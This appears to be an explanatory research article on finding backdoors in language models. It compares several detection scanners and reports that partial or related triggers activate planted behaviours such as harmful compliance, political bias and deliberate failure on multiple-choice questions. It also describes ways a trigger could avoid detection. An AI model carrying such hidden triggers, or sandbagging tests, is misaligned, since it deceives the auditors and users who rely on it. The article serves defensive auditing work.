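| Model | Recovered fragment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | First bar and "DEPLOY" | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "MENT" and the last bar | 100% |
| OpenHermes-13B | "PLOYMENT" and the last bar | 96% |

For each of two other Llama models, the scanner's top candidate was a vertical bar followed by an unrelated question. Only the bar appeared in the actual trigger, but both candidates worked every time.

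When part of a trigger can activate a backdoor, the effective trigger probability is much higher. This is the chance that an input activates the backdoor, whether or not it contains the full trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random five-token sequence matches an exact trigger about three times in 10^23. But if a randomly chosen token from the trigger works half the time, as in Gemma, the odds are much better. A random token from the vocabulary is one of the five trigger tokens with probability 5/32,000, so it activates the backdoor about once in 12,800 tries, which is feasible for a tester who can only make queries.

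Other studies found similar effects with different triggers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* used the trigger "James Bond".

In that 2025 paper, "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also activated the backdoor, though less often, and reversing the word order reduced the rate substantially. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had little effect and that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses.

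When a trigger stands for an idea, related ideas can also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither had appeared as a trigger in training.

Some backdoors activate so often without their trigger that a tester can detect them with ordinary prompts. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), models with short medical phrases as triggers showed the planted behaviour on 28% to 29% of inputs that lacked the phrase, compared with 32% for a model trained to misbehave without a trigger. At a rate of 28%, ten ordinary prompts have a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour. Longer triggers with a distinctive structure confined the behaviour much better.

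An attacker can also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, as in some attacks on image classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### When the model doesn't repeat the trigger

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model reproducing the examples that planted the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a model that rarely did. It responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, in any wording, with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without giving it a topic. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor.

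Haselhorst and colleagues did not test Microsoft's full scanner. They used one sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens, and their trigger had no fixed string that could recur. The trigger also appeared in about 5% of their training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. This lower share explains only part of the difference in results, because a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion would still have written about 25 triggered texts out of 512.

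Their own method looks for unusual processing inside the model:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run both models on around 10,000 ordinary prompts, and train the clean one to reproduce the suspect's internal activations.
3. Run both on a new and varied set of prompts.
4. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

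The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor processing. The two models should therefore differ most near the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written without being told about the backdoors. On the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter came first, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor.

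Another model favoured redistributive policies only if the user both claimed a federal position and asked for a policy view. But prompts about policy and prompts that claimed an official or legal role each scored highly. Seeing activations therefore lets a tester find the conditions one at a time, instead of having to meet both in the same prompt, as they would with outputs alone.

Across eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. Random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. For a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice questions, the method also ranked those questions far above the others. The signal was much weaker for political censorship, where one of the two models scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking.

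The results may overstate how well the method would work on an unknown backdoor, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. When the trigger was an arbitrary string, the top groups contained requests for dangerous help. This suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it didn't reveal the string. The method also worked less well when the clean model came from a different family.

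The scanner ranks groups for a person to investigate. Even a clean model has a top-ranked group, so a top ranking doesn't prove that the model has a trigger. The auditor still has to find a prompt that produces the suspected behaviour.

### What each scanner needs besides queries

The table shows how each method avoids an exhaustive search. The run counts are for the suspect model under the settings described above.

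| Method | Information besides outputs | Runs | How it avoids an exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | None | 3.6 million | It tries only a short list, so the counting bound still applies |
| Weight scan of image LoRAs | Weights, base model and harmless LoRAs | No images generated | The weights give each token its own score |
| Weight scan of language models | Weights, base model and about five harmless models | 0 | It makes no queries, so the bounds don't apply |
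| Microsoft's scanner | Attention and token probabilities | 774 responses, plus three short runs per candidate | Generated text contains the trigger far more often than random text |
| Activation matching | Activations and a clean model | About 15,000 | Prompts near the trigger score highly without activating it |

Only the scoring step of Microsoft's scanner needs access to the model's internals. If an online service let a tester send only the marks that come before a user's message, the tester could generate text, find recurring strings and try each one. Testing 1,000 candidates with 24 questions each would take 24,000 queries, plus the original 510. Many services don't allow such a prompt, and the approach would fail on a model like the Harry Potter one, which hardly ever writes anything close to its trigger.
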